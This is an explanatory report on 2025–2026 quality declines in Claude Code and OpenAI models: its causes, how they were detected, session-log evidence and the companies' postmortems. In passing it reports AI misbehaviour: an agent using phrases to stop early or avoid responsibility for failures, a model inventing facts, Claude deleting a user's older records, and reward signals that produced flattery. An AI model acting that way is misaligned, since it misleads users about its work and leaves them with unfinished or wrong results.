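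A bug in Claude Code deleted the model's old reasoning more often than Anthropic intended. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, to avoid processing the same text again. Because the cache expires when a session is idle, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once after an idle hour, so that less text needed reprocessing when the user came back. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn, and the agent kept working with less and less record of what it had been trying to do.

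The faulty code passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of automated test, another automated check and use by Anthropic's own staff. Each of these could miss a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One affected how internal versions queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to hide the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

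The repeated deletions also made the cached copies useless, so the system had to process more text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Cache misses were another signal of the problem, and a monitor can count them without judging any answers. Anthropic doesn't mention having had an alert for them.

Anthropic told its agent to write less, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. After the release, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it. A drop of that size is easy to miss without thousands of graded answers, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it graded.

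The 3% figure covers only one of the three changes, on one evaluation, so it does not measure the whole decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec puts the fall in the quality of Claude's code at 47%, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. The article gives no details of the method, so the two figures can't be compared.

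Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Nolan reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the charge that it lacked transparency. It published the postmortem on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

### What one developer's session files showed

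Users had their own evidence. Claude Code saves a file for each session on the user's computer, containing every prompt, every file the model read or edited, and every tool call with its result (Pearce, *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*).

benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, analysed 6,852 of these files, which contained 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. The complaint became widely known when Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI, posted it on Claude Code's GitHub page. Claude itself wrote the analysis, from the logs of one developer's four projects. It found that the agent had begun to edit files with much less preparation:

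| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files it had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

How often an agent reads before it edits is a useful measure because anyone with the logs can count it without knowing the correct answers. A sudden fall is a reason to investigate.

The logs are weaker evidence about the cause. The 6.2% represents only 72 edits, so the first period contains about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last. The developer had also started running many more agents at once, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Some of the change in behaviour may have come from the new kinds of work. Claude had deleted most of the January records, which would have given a better baseline.

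The developer also wrote a program to detect phrases the agent used when it tried to stop early or avoid responsibility for a failure. The program was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. This difference is less striking than it looks, because the developer added each phrase after an incident in which the agent used something similar, so the program was designed to detect wording from the bad period.

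The timing also only partly fits Anthropic's explanation. Reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the earliest change in the postmortem. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, named an earlier change that could have contributed. On 9 February, Anthropic had started letting the new Opus 4.6 model determine how long it reasons.

Cherny also disputed the analysis's link between the decline and a change that hid the model's reasoning. He replied that the change affected only what users saw, and that the model still produced the reasoning even though the local files no longer contained it. The analysis had estimated the length of this hidden reasoning from another field in the files. Its estimates support Cherny on this point, because they fell from about 2,200 characters to 560 by early March, when nearly all the reasoning was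 still visible, and stayed at about 600 once it was hidden.

Combining users' records with the company's revealed more. Cherny read five conversations that a user had submitted and checked them against Anthropic's telemetry. He reported in another post that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort level as the cause. The model had invented facts on turns where it produced no reasoning and answered correctly on turns where it reasoned at length. He suggested a setting that forces the model to reason a fixed amount, but users who tried it disagreed about whether it helped. The postmortem does not list this problem among its three causes.

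### Why the causes were hard to find

The two companies had several of the same difficulties, though not in every case:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, August to September 2025 | Anthropic, March to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping changes | Several in one update | Three faults and a load-balancing change | Three changes and two unrelated experiments |
| Weakness of the measures | No sycophancy test, and users liked flattery | Noisy evaluations that missed mistakes Claude recovered from | Evaluations too narrow for the prompt change |
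| Staff using different versions | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Matching complaints to a change | Easy, because there was one large release | Hard, because symptoms varied by platform | Hard, because each change affected different users at different times |
| Time from change to repair | About 4 days | 8 to 42 days, and longer on Amazon's platform | 4 to 34 days |

OpenAI reacted quickly, probably in large part because of how it had released the update. It completed the rollout within two days, and the complaints all pointed to the same new version. A gradual release exposes fewer people to a fault, but some users then complain while others report no problem, as happened to Anthropic.

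An organisation can more easily detect a fault that affects few requests if it records which version and server produced each reply that a user complains about. Suppose 1% of replies normally lead to a complaint, and a fault raises this to 10% for the 0.8% of requests it affects. The overall rate rises to only 1.07%, which looks like ordinary variation. If engineers sort the complaints by server, they can see that one group has ten times the rate of the others.

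In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its coding agent, had got worse. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), neither the staff's own use nor the main product measurements had shown a problem. OpenAI moved all employees to the public version and changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware it ran on. The company found no single large cause, but it did find that some older machines performed slightly worse and that a bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

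According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, even OpenAI's investigation missed another fault in Codex. The user dates the fault to a release on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and reported it with a cause and measurements on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release.

### What became of the promises made in 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems and better tools for investigating users' reports. These plans mainly addressed the systems that run the models. They may have helped there, as the company could confirm immediately in 2026 that those systems were working properly.

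But the 2026 faults were in the product built around the models. A quality check that sends single questions to a model would not resume a session after an hour idle, so it would miss a fault triggered that way. Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users reported, and the company again thanked users for the reports that led it to the causes.

Anthropic's new promises address what went wrong more directly. They include testing every change to Claude Code's prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, releasing risky changes gradually and having more employees use the exact public version. Six months earlier, OpenAI had publicly described moving its own staff to the public version of Codex. Anthropic will also give its AI code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When it tried this on the faulty caching change, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6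 did not. The test covered one bug that engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewer would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good, and to announce even subtle updates. A later, much less serious episode tested the company's ability to find unwanted habits in its models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often.

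In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming. Months later, engineers traced the habit to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. By then the habit had spread beyond that personality, and OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5, which also had it.

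As with the flattery, a reward signal had an unintended effect, and OpenAI started to investigate after users complained. This time it was able to compare replies in live use, separate them by personality and identify the signal responsible. The episode doesn't show whether the promised sycophancy tests work, because the problem was goblins in replies, which nobody had planned to test for.

### Companies choose which failures to explain

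Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, which it said contained more technical detail than it usually shares, was much broader than its first explanation. Willison quotes a status notice from that August, which attributed 56.5 hours of poorer answers from Claude Opus 4.1 to one cause, a rollout of the software that runs the models. The postmortem, published on 17 September, added two more faults, more models and a start date almost three weeks earlier. The worst hour came after the period described in the notice, which a reader would have taken to be the whole incident.

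The companies also decide what to include in their postmortems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that users wanted to know why Claude Code was passing some tasks to a cheaper model, a question the postmortem doesn't address. Others suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money, not to shorten waits as it claimed. Anthropic has denied deliberately making its models worse, and outsiders can't check its reasons from session files.

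All three declines became public after many users had complained. OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in similarly followed a disclosure by Hugging Face. Users are less likely to notice a decline when an agent works unattended or when the worse answers still look plausible. These postmortems can't show how often quality declines, because they leave out bad updates that tests stopped before release and declines that nobody noticed.
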